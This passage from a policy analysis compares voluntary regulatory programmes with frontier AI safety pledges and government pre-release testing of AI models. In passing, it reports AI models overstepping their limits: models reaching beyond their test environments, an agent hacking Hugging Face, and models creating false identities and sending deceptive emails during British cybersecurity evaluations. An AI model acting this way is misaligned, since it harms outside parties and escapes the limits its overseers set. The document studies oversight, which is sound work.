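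This means that an accusation of a broken promise can now have legal consequences. In February 2026 the Midas Project, a group that monitors AI companies, alleged that OpenAI had released a coding model, GPT-5.3-Codex, without safeguards that its own framework required for models with strong hacking abilities. OpenAI replied that the framework required those safeguards only if such a model could also act autonomously over long periods, and said it was confident it had complied. In 2024 the same dispute would have affected only OpenAI's reputation. After OpenAI's agent hacked Hugging Face, plaintiffs in a class action also cited the Californian law, according to Duball in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, although only the state's attorney general can seek penalties under it.

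New York's RAISE Act, which the governor signed in December 2025, takes a similar approach. It is due to apply from January 2027, and developers will have only 72 hours to report a safety incident. Penalties can reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

### The accord of September 2026

The federal government continued to rely on pledges. By September 2026, with congressional elections five weeks away, it was under pressure to act because OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had all disclosed that models had reached beyond their test environments. The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026) reports that a Reuters/Ipsos poll that month found 73 per cent of respondents worried that AI companies had not done enough to prevent serious harm.

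On 29 September President Trump and the leaders of six companies signed an accord at the White House. Reports give it two titles. Webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026), which quotes the document at length, calls it the "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities". *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) calls it the "White House Accord on Super Intelligence", after the term Trump had just ordered federal agencies to use in place of "artificial intelligence". Both describe it as a page of text with a page of signatures.

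Each company promised four layers of control:

1. Internal controls that monitor what its models can do and whether they behave as intended, in training and in use. These cover cybersecurity, biological and chemical threats, and should ensure that models don't hack or enter technical systems in unintended ways.
2. An internal team that checks whether the controls work and whether the company fixes any problems.
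3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator that assesses the same controls.
4. An independent committee of the company's board that receives reports from the people running the controls and from both sets of auditors, and makes sure the company acts on them.

The companies also agreed to meet regularly to update safety standards. The document says it may eventually "make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations", but it commits the companies to the steps either way. Trump called it "morally binding". It contains no penalties, and at first it had no deadlines.

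### Who wrote it and who signed

Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, was the accord's main author, according to *‘This is a start’: Zuckerberg drafted the Trump AI accord* (Stan, 2026), which draws on reporting by Semafor and Politico. The idea came from a conversation he had with Mike Johnson, Speaker of the House of Representatives, at a state dinner the week before. Zuckerberg discussed it with Jensen Huang of Nvidia and sent a draft to the other executives before they met Trump for lunch. Huang helped gather support, and he and administration officials helped shape the text.

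The six signatories were Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and xAI. Elon Musk signed for xAI, which later reports list under SpaceX, its owner since earlier that year. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, and Amazon's founder, Jeff Bezos, attended the lunch, but neither company signed, and neither seems to have publicly explained why.

General reluctance to make pledges can't be the explanation for those two, as their record shows.

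| Developer | White House 2023 | Seoul 2024 | European code, safety chapter | Accord of 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | Signed | Signed | Signed | Did not sign |
| Anthropic | Signed | Signed | Signed | Signed |
| Google | Signed | Signed | Signed | Signed |
| Meta | Signed | Signed | Refused | Signed |
| Microsoft | Signed | Signed | Signed | Did not sign |
| OpenAI | Signed | Signed | Signed | Signed |
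| xAI | Did not sign | Signed | Signed | Signed |

These seven American developers gave 24 of 28 possible signatures, or 86 per cent. One of the four missing signatures is weak evidence of reluctance, because Musk had announced xAI only days before the first companies made their commitments in July 2023. Frontier developers do not ignore optional pathways in general.

Meta's choices are the most informative. The accord's four layers roughly match the four responsibilities for risk in Commitment 8 of the European code, so dislike of that structure can't explain why Meta refused the code. But the accord is far shorter and leaves out copyright. Its auditors' findings go to the company's own board, whereas reports under the European code go to a regulator that can impose fines. The accord therefore carried much less disclosure risk and lock-in, and Meta had written its terms.

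### How much the accord was worth to signatories

Fear of a federal law probably did little to persuade the companies. On the day of the signing, Trump promised never to "stifle the growth" of AI and rejected calls for guardrails (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026, *Read the deal*). Duball reports that Congress was at an impasse and that Johnson called consensus on AI legislation "elusive".

Public opinion is a likelier motive. Three of the signatories had recently disclosed embarrassing incidents. Signing required little of them and let them stand beside the president and describe what they were doing about safety. An executive who came to the White House and then refused to sign might also have expected awkward questions, though Microsoft and Amazon appear to have refused without much trouble.

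The accord may also have made legislation less likely, as early voluntary effort does in Fleckinger and Glachant's model. Its supporters disagreed about whether more should follow. In *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, Basu (2026) reports that David Sacks, an adviser to Trump on AI, treated the accord as proof that the companies were accepting responsibility, while Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called it only "a start". Zuckerberg also described it as a start. In *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, a comment for the libertarian Cato Institute, Londono (2026) welcomed the accord as a path to self-regulation but thought it left other questions open. Alex Pascal of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center rejected the whole approach, telling NPR that only legal liability, regulation and an end to the race between developers would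 reduce the risks.

### The deadlines set in December

In October a White House task force, the Super Intelligence Force, began work and told developers to report incidents. It warned that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated" (Stan, 2026, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*). On 3 December the task force and the six signatories agreed on dates for the accord's promises. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) lists the dates from the White House's statement.

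| By the end of | What each company agreed to do |
|---|---|
| December 2026 | Set up its own team to watch over the safety of its models |
| December 2026 | Engage an auditor from outside the company |
| December 2026 | Publish a plan, with dates, for its technical safety controls |
| January 2027 | Adopt minimum standards for those controls |
| January 2027 | Try to have an independent committee of its board meet and check that it is keeping to the accord |

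The accord's deadlines make it easier to check than the 2023 commitments. In January 2027, a journalist will be able to ask each company whether it has an auditor and who the auditor is. Wang and colleagues had recommended that future pledges be precise, fit each company's role in the industry, and let the public verify what companies do. The deadlines are only partly precise, because they give exact dates but are vague about what companies are supposed to do by then.

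The companies set no date for finishing an audit, so an auditor hired by 31 December could take years to report. They also set no date for having the safety controls fully in operation, and missing a deadline still carries no penalty. Faisal (2026), in *Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31*, notes that the controls are to cover undefined "critical areas" and that the White House said the companies "will aim" to meet the measures.

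The choice of auditor may matter more than the date. Medical device makers also hired and paid their own inspectors under the FDA's programme, but they had to choose from organisations that the FDA had accredited and trained, and the reports went to the agency. The accord requires AI auditors to be independent, but it doesn't provide for anyone outside the company to check their independence or competence. Under the published terms, the findings go to the company's board, and the company has no duty to share them with the government or the public. Outsiders could therefore find it hard to tell a thorough audit from a superficial one.

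The six companies also have the same list of tasks, although Nvidia mainly makes chips. Microsoft and Amazon didn't sign, so they have no deadlines. They may still learn a good deal about the work, because the task force plans to communicate with the signatories through the Frontier Model Forum, which Microsoft helped found and Amazon joined in 2024.

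## Government testing of AI models before release

The pledges mostly let each developer test its own models or choose who would. In pre-release testing, government staff examine the model themselves, so a developer has to hand over its most valuable product before it goes on sale. Five large American developers have nevertheless agreed to this with the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), an office in the Commerce Department. In August 2026 the White House completed a second arrangement, in which national security officials have the main role. It has not disclosed the terms.

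### What a developer gives and gets

CAISI is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which develops measurements and technical standards but does not license products. CAISI began under President Biden as the US AI Safety Institute.

A developer that signs an agreement gives CAISI access to its major new models before and after public release, according to *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*, NIST's announcement of the first two agreements. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, which announced three more, says developers frequently supply versions with reduced safeguards so that evaluators can examine a model's abilities thoroughly. Evaluators from other agencies may take part, and some testing can happen in classified settings.

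In return, the developer gets feedback on how to make the model safer, and its researchers can work with the government's to measure and reduce risks. It also deals with one office, since the Commerce Department has made CAISI the industry's main point of contact for testing. Government specialists presumably know things about foreign hackers and weapons that a company cannot lawfully find out. In Fox Business' *Trump admin to review AI models from Google, Microsoft, xAI*, Microsoft gave a more general reason for joining, saying that good tests help it check that its systems work as intended and stay ahead of risks such as AI-driven cyberattacks.

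The transaction cost is hard to estimate because neither CAISI nor the developers seem to have published figures for the time engineers spend arranging access and answering evaluators' questions.

The agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic did not provide for public transparency about the tests, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a briefing for members of Congress. This lowers the risk of disclosure, since a bad result need not reach customers or rivals, but it also makes a good result less valuable because the developer may have nothing to show anyone. A crop developer, by contrast, gets a letter that the FDA posts online. The two announcements don't explain how CAISI protects a developer's secrets, but CAISI has signed a research agreement with OpenMined, a non-profit that builds software for secure computing between organisations,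 to study evaluation methods that protect privacy (NIST's *Announcement*).

Neither announcement mentions any power to delay or forbid a release. NIST describes the changes that follow a test as "voluntary product improvements", so the developer decides what to do about a bad result. That makes the tests much less threatening than an inspection of a medical device factory, which could lead the FDA to close it.

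### Who signed, and whether Meta did

OpenAI and Anthropic signed their agreements on 29 August 2024. Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI did not sign until 5 May 2026. By then a new administration had renegotiated the earlier agreements to fit the commerce secretary's instructions and its own AI Action Plan. The Congressional Research Service sees a wider shift in federal policy over the same period, from making AI systems safe in themselves to protecting against threats such as cyberattacks. A developer that signs one of these agreements can't be sure that later officials will want the same things from it.

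CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations by May 2026, about two a month since the first agreements. That figure includes tests of models already on sale, and there is no count of the models developers released without a test. It shows that the agreements led to real work, but it doesn't measure how fully each company has kept to its agreement.

The two announcements name five of the seven American developers whose records on pledges were compared earlier, all but Amazon and Meta, so uptake was 71 per cent. *The US is pressing Meta to let it review its AI* (Stanciuc, 2026), which draws on the New York Times, describes Meta as the only holdout among major US developers. If Amazon is left out on that basis, uptake was five out of six, or 83 per cent.

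The White House was pressing Meta to join by late June 2026. Meta replied, *'We hope to sign the agreement soon'*, which Hale (2026) used as a headline. Meta then attended a White House meeting on 4 August about the new framework for reviewing models. The companies there agreed to the framework, according to Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy*.

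That framework is separate from the CAISI agreements. By early December neither Meta nor CAISI appeared to have announced an agreement between them, although NIST had announced the other five at once. Meta may have signed without publicity or decided that the new framework made a separate agreement unnecessary. It is reported only to have accepted the August framework.

Meta doesn't seem to have explained the delay publicly. It had already refused the European code, so it was evidently willing to be the odd one out, but this time it said it hoped to join. That may be partly because a CAISI agreement is more flexible than the code and carries no fines. The timing also fits the argument that refusals become harder to explain as more firms join, since the White House pressure became public seven weeks after three more rivals signed.

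### Similar tests in Britain

The British government's AI Security Institute also tests frontier models. The American institute planned from the start to work closely with it when giving feedback to OpenAI and Anthropic. Microsoft announced a similar agreement with the British institute alongside its American one.

Besides leaks, testing carries the risk that models will act against real people and organisations without authorisation. Two models took 19 such actions during the British institute's cybersecurity evaluations in July 2026, Nolan reports. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two. The actions included creating false identities on a website for programmers and sending deceptive emails. The institute had deliberately given the models internet access, and it is now building tighter network controls and live monitoring.

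The institute disclosed these results and named both models. A developer whose model goes through British tests may therefore get publicity, some of it unwelcome, that the American agreements do not provide for. OpenAI and Anthropic had both already disclosed incidents of their own, so the extra embarrassment was probably small, but it would be greater for a developer with a clean record.

### The order of 2 June 2026

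President Trump's Executive Order 14409 created a second route to testing, focused on models' hacking abilities. The order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), gave officials 60 days to design a voluntary process with the following steps.

1. The National Security Agency (NSA), which gathers electronic intelligence and protects government systems, works with other agencies on a classified test of hacking ability. The NSA's director decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models".
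2. A developer may ask the government whether a model it is working on is covered.
3. If it is, the developer may give the government access for up to 30 days before it plans to release the model to "other trusted partners".
4. The developer and the government choose those partners together. They get the model early so that they can strengthen the security of critical infrastructure, such as power and water systems.

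The 30 days come before the release to trusted partners, which may come before the public release. The coverage test is also classified, so a developer has to approach the government and describe an unfinished product to find out if its model is covered.

The order is more explicit about protecting secrets than CAISI's announcements are. It makes access subject to "appropriate" requirements on confidentiality, cybersecurity, insider risk, intellectual property, use and nondisclosure, but leaves the details to the framework. A standard clause at the end states that the order creates no rights enforceable against the government, so a developer that wanted to sue over a leak would have to rely on a contract or some other law. The Congressional Research Service warns that gathering sensitive details about many models in federal systems could make those systems a target. It expects participants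 may face more probing questions about a model's design, its training data and the results of the company's own attempts to misuse it.

The order's section on testing does not authorise any mandatory licence, preclearance or permit for developing or releasing a model, so officials cannot use the order to make the voluntary process compulsory. Congress could still pass a law to do so, and agencies could still use the powers they already have.

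### From 90 days to 30

Trump postponed signing a broader order planned for 21 May, saying he did not like "certain aspects" of it. The delay reportedly followed calls from David Sacks and other technology industry leaders (Mitchell, 2026, *Trump Signs Scaled-Back Executive Order on Preventing AI Cyber Threats*). The unsigned draft allowed the government 90 days with each model, according to IAPP's *Unpacking the White House executive order on frontier AI cybersecurity*. The signed version allowed 30 days. This sequence suggests that industry objections shortened the window, although it isn't clear how much the callers said about the 90 days.

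A developer would care about the length of the testing window because a longer one can delay its launch. Suppose a company finishes a model 20 days before its planned launch, and each day of delay costs it $5 million. If the government uses all of a 30-day window, the launch slips by 10 days and the company loses $50 million. If the government uses all of a 90-day window, the launch slips by 70 days and the company loses $350 million. Tripling the window multiplies the cost by seven because the first 20 days cause no delay in either case.

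The company could avoid the loss by submitting an earlier version while still developing the model. But officials reportedly told developers to submit models as close to launch-ready as possible. This makes the tests more relevant, since a developer may change an early version a good deal before release, but it also makes more of the 30 days likely to be real delay.

### A framework that only participants can read

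The White House said it had completed the framework by the 1 August deadline. Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026) reported that it would not say what the framework contained, who had seen it or when companies would start using it. The next day it went through the terms with companies at a private meeting. Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) reported that only participating companies will get the details.

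The White House had not published the framework by 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026), or by 13 October, according to Conner's *The Many Open Questions* (2026), and does not seem to have released it since. Most public information about it comes from unnamed people who attended the meeting or heard about it, so the right-hand column below is less certain than the left.

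| | CAISI agreements | The August framework |
|---|---|---|
| Who tests | CAISI, with evaluators from other agencies | Officials from several agencies, with a key role for the NSA |
| Which models | Major new models from companies that have signed | Closed models with state-of-the-art abilities that pose national security risks |
| When | Before and after release | Up to 30 days before release to trusted partners |
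| Who takes part | OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI | No official list |
| Published terms | Summaries in NIST's announcements | None beyond the executive order |

A "closed" model is one whose weights the developer does not release. One person familiar with the briefing told Nolan that officials had not clearly defined "state-of-the-art" or "national-security risk". Nolan also cites a report that submitted models would stay in high-security environments, with detailed logs of who used them and limits on employees' access. If those limits apply to the developer's own staff, they could harm the developer more than the delay does, because developers use unreleased models in their own work and might have to do without their best one for up to a month.

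The framework apparently leaves out open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Their developers avoid the burden of a review, but some worry that customers will prefer closed models with the government's approval. The tests are not supposed to be an endorsement, but the CFPB's letter to Upstart wasn't either, and investors and customers seem to have treated it as one.

A company left out of the discussions has almost no basis for deciding whether to join. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google commented on a draft, according to The Next Web, so they had some chance to shape the terms. Semafor's *White House silent on public release of its AI framework* pointed out that companies without a briefing could face a complicated choice about whether to opt in. They can't estimate the staff time, the disclosure risk or the length of the delay until they have joined, or at least entered talks. Large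 companies can afford lawyers to find out, but a small developer may stay away.

Secrecy also weakens the pressure to join. DiMolfetta (2026) reports in *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says* that in late August the NSA's deputy director discussed the agency's role in the programme without saying which companies were taking part. Newspapers could call Meta a holdout from the CAISI agreements because NIST had named the developers that signed. A developer that declines the August framework may never have to explain itself unless an official tells a reporter.

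The government has good reasons to keep the test questions secret, since publishing a test of hacking ability might help attackers or let developers train a model to pass it. Those reasons apply less to the rules on who takes part and how long a review lasts. The Cato Institute (2026) argues that the secrecy invites suspicion that a model passed because of its maker's political connections. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the NSA's director both helps set the threshold and judges which models meet it, with no outside expert to catch mistakes. If buyers share these doubts, passing the review will do less for a developer's reputation.

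### How free developers are to refuse

No law penalises a developer for refusing either kind of test, but critics doubt that the choice is free. Conner calls the framework a "de facto" licensing system. Nolan quotes Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, calling it a "behind-closed-doors de facto licensing regime". Whether they are right depends on what a developer could expect to lose by refusing.

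A developer that declines testing might lose sales to the government. On 5 June, three days after the executive order, Trump issued a memorandum on AI for national security. He told agencies to work with industry to make the most advanced models "broadly available" to national security staff, and to make sure that the systems they adopt are reliable and controllable. A company that wants this business has a reason to stay on good terms with the officials who test models, some of whom work for agencies that would use them. This motive is plausible, but there is little direct evidence for it. The Congressional Research Service's account of the memorandum doesn't mention participation in testing as a condition of purchase, and no developer appears to have given government contracts as its reason for joining.

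There is better evidence for public pressure, because the White House openly pressed Meta and the company responded within days, though only with a statement of hope. Fear of a new law probably matters less. Members of Congress have proposed compulsory tests for certain models, and Representative Lori Trahan is a sponsor of the FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan bill that would give oversight to a civilian agency, but Congress had not agreed on any of these proposals by the time of the September accord.

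In June, the government also showed that it could take a model off the market without a licensing system. It placed Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5 under Commerce Department export controls, and Anthropic had to suspend access to them. Officials then worked with the company to strengthen security before the models became available again, according to Forlini (2026), *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework*.

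The dates don't support the idea that developers signed CAISI agreements for fear of being treated as Anthropic was, since all five known signatories had joined by 5 May. Anthropic itself had had an agreement since 2024, and it did not protect the company. OpenAI worked closely with the government before releasing GPT-5.6 on 9 July, and Google gave officials early access to a cybersecurity model later that month, but both already had agreements. No published account seems to connect the export controls with any developer's decision to take part. The Congressional Research Service suggests that Congress look into how the action against Anthropic affects industry compliance, which implies that the effect was not yet known in July.

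In theory, a voluntary early review could lower or raise a developer's expected loss from a government suspension. Suppose a developer thinks there is a 5 per cent chance that the government will suspend its next model after release, at a cost of $200 million. The expected loss is $10 million. If an early review lets the developer fix whatever would have alarmed officials, the chance might fall to 1 per cent and the expected loss to $2 million, so the review is worth $8 million before other costs. But the review might instead reveal an ability that officials would otherwise have missed. If that raises the chance of a suspension to 8 per cent, the expected loss rises to $16 million, and volunteering leaves the developer $6 million worse off.

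Device makers feared the second possibility, but it may matter less to frontier developers, because millions of people use a new model within weeks and a dangerous ability is unlikely to stay hidden for long. CAISI itself cannot suspend a model, but it belongs to the department that administers export controls. A cautious company would want to know whether CAISI can pass test results to the export control office, and the published summaries of the agreements do not make this clear.

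## What the cases have in common and what they predict for AI

Most of the frontier developers agreed to give CAISI unreleased models, while hardly any device makers asked for an inspection, even though the developers seem to take the bigger risk. Comparing the eight cases helps to explain such differences. The EPA's two programmes have separate rows because they had so little in common, and the ratings of low, moderate and high are rough judgements.

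| Programme | Uptake | Fulfilment | Entry cost | Disclosure risk | Lock-in | Uncertainty | Reward | Background threat |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Project XL | About 50 projects, the EPA's target | Good in the seven oldest projects | High | Low | Moderate | High | Large | Very weak |
| Performance Track | More than 500 sites | Doubtful | Low | Low | Low | Low | Small | Very weak |
| Accredited device inspections | Five in almost four years | Not applicable | Low | High | Low | Moderate | Small | None |
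| Optional nuclear maintenance rule | One plant in 12 years | Unknown | High for the first applicant | Low | Low | High | Moderate | None |
| CFPB no-action letters | Six letters | Upstart left early | Moderate | Moderate | High | High | Moderate | Weak |
| FDA reviews of GM crops | Nearly every developer | Firms supplied the data the FDA asked for | Low | Low | Low | Low | Moderate | Weak |
| European AI code, safety chapter | Seven of eight leading American and European developers | Mostly not public | High | High, but similar for firms that refuse | Moderate | High, but similar for firms that refuse | Moderate | The law applies already |
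| Frontier AI pledges | 24 of 28 possible signatures | Patchy | Low | Low | Low | Low | Small | Weak |
| CAISI testing | Five of seven large American developers | More than 40 evaluations, but no count of models missed | Unknown | Moderate | Low | Moderate | Small | Unclear |

### Which causes track uptake

The size of the reward is a poor guide to uptake. Nuclear operators spent a decade ignoring a chance to save on maintenance, while AI developers signed pledges for little more than good publicity. The expense or effort of taking part is no better a guide by itself. An accredited inspection added perhaps $5,000 to a device maker's costs and almost nobody wanted one, whereas most leading AI developers signed the European code even though it takes a lot of work to follow.

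Disclosure risk seems to explain the cases only when it is measured by what a firm reveals by joining beyond what it would have to reveal anyway. A device maker that stayed out might not see an inspector for years, so nearly everything it showed a hired inspector was extra disclosure. A developer that refuses the European code must still report to the AI Office. CAISI learns things it would not otherwise know, but it can't order a developer to do anything about them.

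Of the factors compared, uncertainty about what a company would get is most closely associated with low uptake. Companies could not predict what they would get from Project XL, the nuclear rule or a no-action letter, and few took part. They knew roughly what to expect from Performance Track, a GM crop review or a pledge, and many took part. The European code is an exception, because developers signed it without knowing how strictly the AI Office would interpret it, but the consequences of refusing were just as uncertain.

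A strong threat can produce high uptake, as it did when Canada made the single audit a condition of selling devices. But most of the programmes with high uptake had only a weak threat, so a strong one isn't necessary. Lock-in was clearly important only for Upstart.

Refusal was also more awkward in some industries than in others. GM crops and frontier AI have so few developers that outsiders notice which ones haven't joined. Few companies run nuclear plants either, but an operator that refuses just spends more on maintenance than it has to, and nobody thinks less of it for that.

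### How much eight cases can show

Eight cases are too few to separate this many possible causes. GM crop reviews were cheap and predictable, they took place before the product was on sale, and the industry was small. Any of these could explain why nearly everyone took part. The cases are also better documented than most because something notable happened in them, so programmes with moderate uptake are missing from the sample. For most of the older programmes, nobody counted how many firms were eligible.

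*From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (Rost, 2026) compares six ways of governing AI, from court rulings on sentencing software to the voluntary commitments of frontier developers, and faces the same difficulty. Oversight was generally weaker where the AI was more capable, but Rost could not tell whether capable AI is harder to oversee or whether its developers had chosen weak arrangements. Rost therefore offers the pattern only as a hypothesis.

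### Who joined a toxic chemicals pledge

Studies of hundreds or thousands of firms can better separate the causes. The closest older equivalent to a frontier AI pledge is the EPA's 33/50 programme, which began in 1991. The agency asked companies to help cut releases of 17 toxic chemicals from 1988 levels by a third by 1992 and by half by 1995. Members filed a plan but were free to go back on it, according to Resources' *A Voluntary Approach to Environmental Regulation*.

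Innes and Sam (2008) report in *Voluntary Pollution Reductions and the Enforcement of Environmental Law* that the EPA invited 10,167 firms and 1,294 (13 per cent) accepted. Even a pledge that is easy to sign can therefore fail to attract most firms. But the firms that joined had produced 59 per cent of the releases in 1990, so the programme covered a much larger share of the pollution than of the firms invited.

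In *Why Do Firms Volunteer to Exceed Environmental Regulations?*, Arora and Cason (1996) found that large firms with the greatest toxic releases were the most likely to join the EPA's 33/50 Program, and that participation was higher in industries that had more contact with consumers. In *EPA's Voluntary 33/50 Program*, Khanna and Damon (1999) found that public recognition and the chance to avoid the costs of legal liability and compulsory rules were strong incentives for chemical firms to join.

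Innes and Sam tested a longer list of motives on 325 manufacturers, estimating how much each factor changed the probability of joining when the others stayed the same. The manufacturers were all listed on the stock market, and 165 of them (51 per cent) had joined, about four times the rate among all the firms the EPA invited. Members averaged 34,000 employees and non-members 5,000. The large, well-known companies that most resemble frontier developers were therefore much more likely to join than the rest.

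A recent enforcement action against a firm raised its probability of joining the EPA's programme by about 12 percentage points. The EPA had promised to treat members and non-members alike, but Innes and Sam found that members got lighter scrutiny afterwards. Officials inspected 32 per cent of members' plants and 25 per cent of non-members' in a typical year before the programme, and 30 and 28 per cent once it was under way. Firms may therefore join in the hope of goodwill that no official has offered. Innes and Sam also found that firms in industries facing boycotts were more likely to join. Unlike Arora and Cason, they found no sign that selling directly to consumers made a firm more likely to do so.

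The pledge's effect on pollution is less clear. Khanna and Damon found that it reduced pollution. Innes and Sam cite later work that no longer found an effect after adjusting for changes over time. *Reassessment of the impact of the EPA's voluntary 33/50 program* (2012) again found that participants cut pollution faster, but by a smaller margin when it used firm-level data on who had joined. McGuire, Hoang and Prakash, in *How Voluntary Environmental Programs Reduce Pollution*, conclude that members kept adopting more pollution controls after the programme ended, though some were of a less desirable kind.

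### How a programme can attract the wrong firms

Adverse selection, in which a programme attracts the firms its organisers least want, differs from moral hazard, in which a firm joins and then makes less effort because membership protects it.

Suppose an environmental label is worth $20,000 to a clean factory, which already has a good name, and $60,000 to a dirty one, which needs to improve its image. If joining costs $10,000 and nobody checks the members, both factories join and the public learns nothing from the label. Raising the fee to $30,000 makes matters worse, because then only the dirty factory joins.

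A check works better than a fee because it costs the two factories different amounts. Suppose the fee is still $10,000, but a member must also pass an inspection. The clean factory spends $5,000 preparing for it, and the dirty one would have to spend $80,000 on new equipment. The clean factory still gains $5,000 by joining, but the dirty one would lose $30,000, so it stays out.

Responsible Care is the best-known example of a programme that may have attracted the wrong firms. The American chemical industry's trade association created it in 1989, five years after an accident at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. A board member of the association described its approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". Members had to adopt more than 100 management practices, but they set their own targets and assessed their own progress.

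King and Lenox's *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* followed 3,606 plants belonging to about 1,500 firms from 1987 to 1996. It scored each plant by how far its toxic pollution was above or below the estimated normal level for a plant of its size and type. Firms were more likely to be members if they were larger, better known or dirtier. Members improved no faster than non-members, and in some versions of the analysis more slowly.

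The evidence of adverse selection is weaker than it looks, because the trade association required its members to adopt Responsible Care. A firm might have belonged in order to lobby the government and accepted the code because it had to. King and Lenox also note that members may have looked dirtier because they reported their emissions more carefully.

The lack of improvement is better established. In *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, Gamper-Rabindran and Finger object that King and Lenox's main method did not account for firms choosing whether to join. To correct for this, they predicted each firm's membership partly from conditions at its other plants, which should not directly affect pollution at the plant they were studying. Among 2,735 plants between 1988 and 2001, they still found no reduction due to membership. In several versions of the analysis, members' air pollution per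 employee, weighted by toxicity, rose by 7 to 9 per cent compared with similar plants.

Members may still have benefited. Barnett and King's *Good Fences Make Good Neighbors* found that an accident at one chemical company harmed others in the industry, and that this harm decreased after the industry set up its self-regulatory programme. If the public gives a whole industry credit for a code, firms have a reason to join whether or not it changes what they do.

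### Why Responsible Care and ISO 14001 point in different directions

ISO 14001, an international standard for environmental management, has a better record. To be certified, a site must review its effects on the environment, plan improvements, assign responsibility for them and correct any problems. It doesn't have to meet a particular limit on pollution. Setting up the system and having it audited costs from $25,000 to more than $100,000 per site, according to Potoski and Prakash in *Green Clubs and Voluntary Governance*.

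Potoski and Prakash studied 3,709 American sites, of which 151 had a certificate by the end of 2001. They estimated what made a site likely to join and used this to adjust their comparison of members with non-members. After this adjustment, certification reduced the time a site spent in breach of air pollution rules by about 25 days a year. The difference in simple averages was only about four days, so most of the estimated benefit depends on whether the adjustment was right.

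Sites that had broken the rules about half the time were the most likely to adopt the standard, and those that had always or never complied were the least likely. Frequent inspections also made a site more likely to adopt it, which fits the finding that firms with a recent enforcement action were more willing to join the 33/50 programme.

Fear of disclosure deterred firms less than the experience of device makers would suggest. An audit can uncover violations, and about half of American states gave some legal protection to firms that found and reported their own, but sites in those states were no more likely to join than sites elsewhere. However, the EPA opposed such laws, so firms may not have trusted the protection.

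Later evidence from Responsible Care casts doubt on the explanation Potoski and Prakash favour, that outside audits account for the difference between the two programmes. Responsible Care made outside certification compulsory in 2005. *Third Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs* (Vidovic, Khanna and Delgado) compared 821 plants before and after the change and found no clear average effect on emissions. *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents* (Li, Khanna and Vidovic) found no significant effect on accidents at 1,136 sites. King, in Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, reports signs that the reforms had helped. He also puts direct penalties for breaking the rules ahead of impartial checks in a list of what makes such programmes work.

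A simpler explanation is that the studies measured different things. Potoski and Prakash measured compliance with the law, including the paperwork a permit requires, while King and Lenox measured pollution. A system of audits and assigned responsibilities could easily help a factory file its reports on time without reducing its pollution. If so, both results could be right. Similarly, AI auditors might confirm that a developer has the right committees and procedures without showing that its models are any safer.

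### What the older cases predict, and what AI developers did

The five older cases suggest eight predictions about AI developers. These predictions were written in late 2026, when the developers' behaviour was already known, so a match with that behaviour is weaker evidence than a successful forecast would be.

| Prediction | Basis in the older cases | What AI developers did | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
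| They quickly join programmes that cost little and reveal little | Performance Track and GM crop reviews | Large American developers gave 24 of 28 possible signatures | Borne out |
| Proof lags behind promises | Performance Track members missed many goals, and the FDA saw only summaries of crop data | Companies had public evidence for 53% of the indicators for their 2023 commitments | Borne out |
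| They keep the right to revise or leave | Upstart gave up its letter when reviews threatened to slow its updates | They write and revise their own safety frameworks, and may leave the European code | Borne out |
| Those that refuse cite legal uncertainty | 3M feared lawsuits by citizens, and device makers feared lawsuits by patients | Meta cited it when refusing the European code | Borne out, but only once |
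| They won't show officials what those officials would not otherwise see | Device makers avoided inspections | Five developers let CAISI test models before release | Contradicted |
| They wait for others to try an uncertain process | Nuclear operators waited ten years for the first approval | Three developers joined CAISI testing 20 months after the first two, but about 26 companies signed the European code within three weeks | Borne out for testing, contradicted for the code |
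| A label that is easy to get attracts firms that are not the best performers | Performance Track attracted outgoing firms | Nobody measured how safe the developers were before they signed | Untested |
| Uptake jumps when joining becomes a condition of sale by a fixed date | Canada's rule on device audits | No government has tried this with a voluntary AI programme | Untested |

A company that cites legal uncertainty for refusing may not be giving its real reason. Legal uncertainty is respectable to cite in public, and a company that feared the results of a test would be unlikely to admit it. xAI gave reasons other than legal uncertainty for signing only part of the European code, and Microsoft and Amazon seem to have given none for staying out of the September accord.

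The failed prediction about disclosure is the most useful result in the table because it suggests that developers care less about how much officials see than about what officials can do with the information. If CAISI could block a release, developers might treat its tests much as device makers treated inspections.

The first prediction is also less general than it looks. The 33/50 pledge was easy to sign, but only one firm in eight joined. AI developers' high uptake is probably due more to their being large, few and well known than to the ease of signing.

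### Where the comparison breaks down

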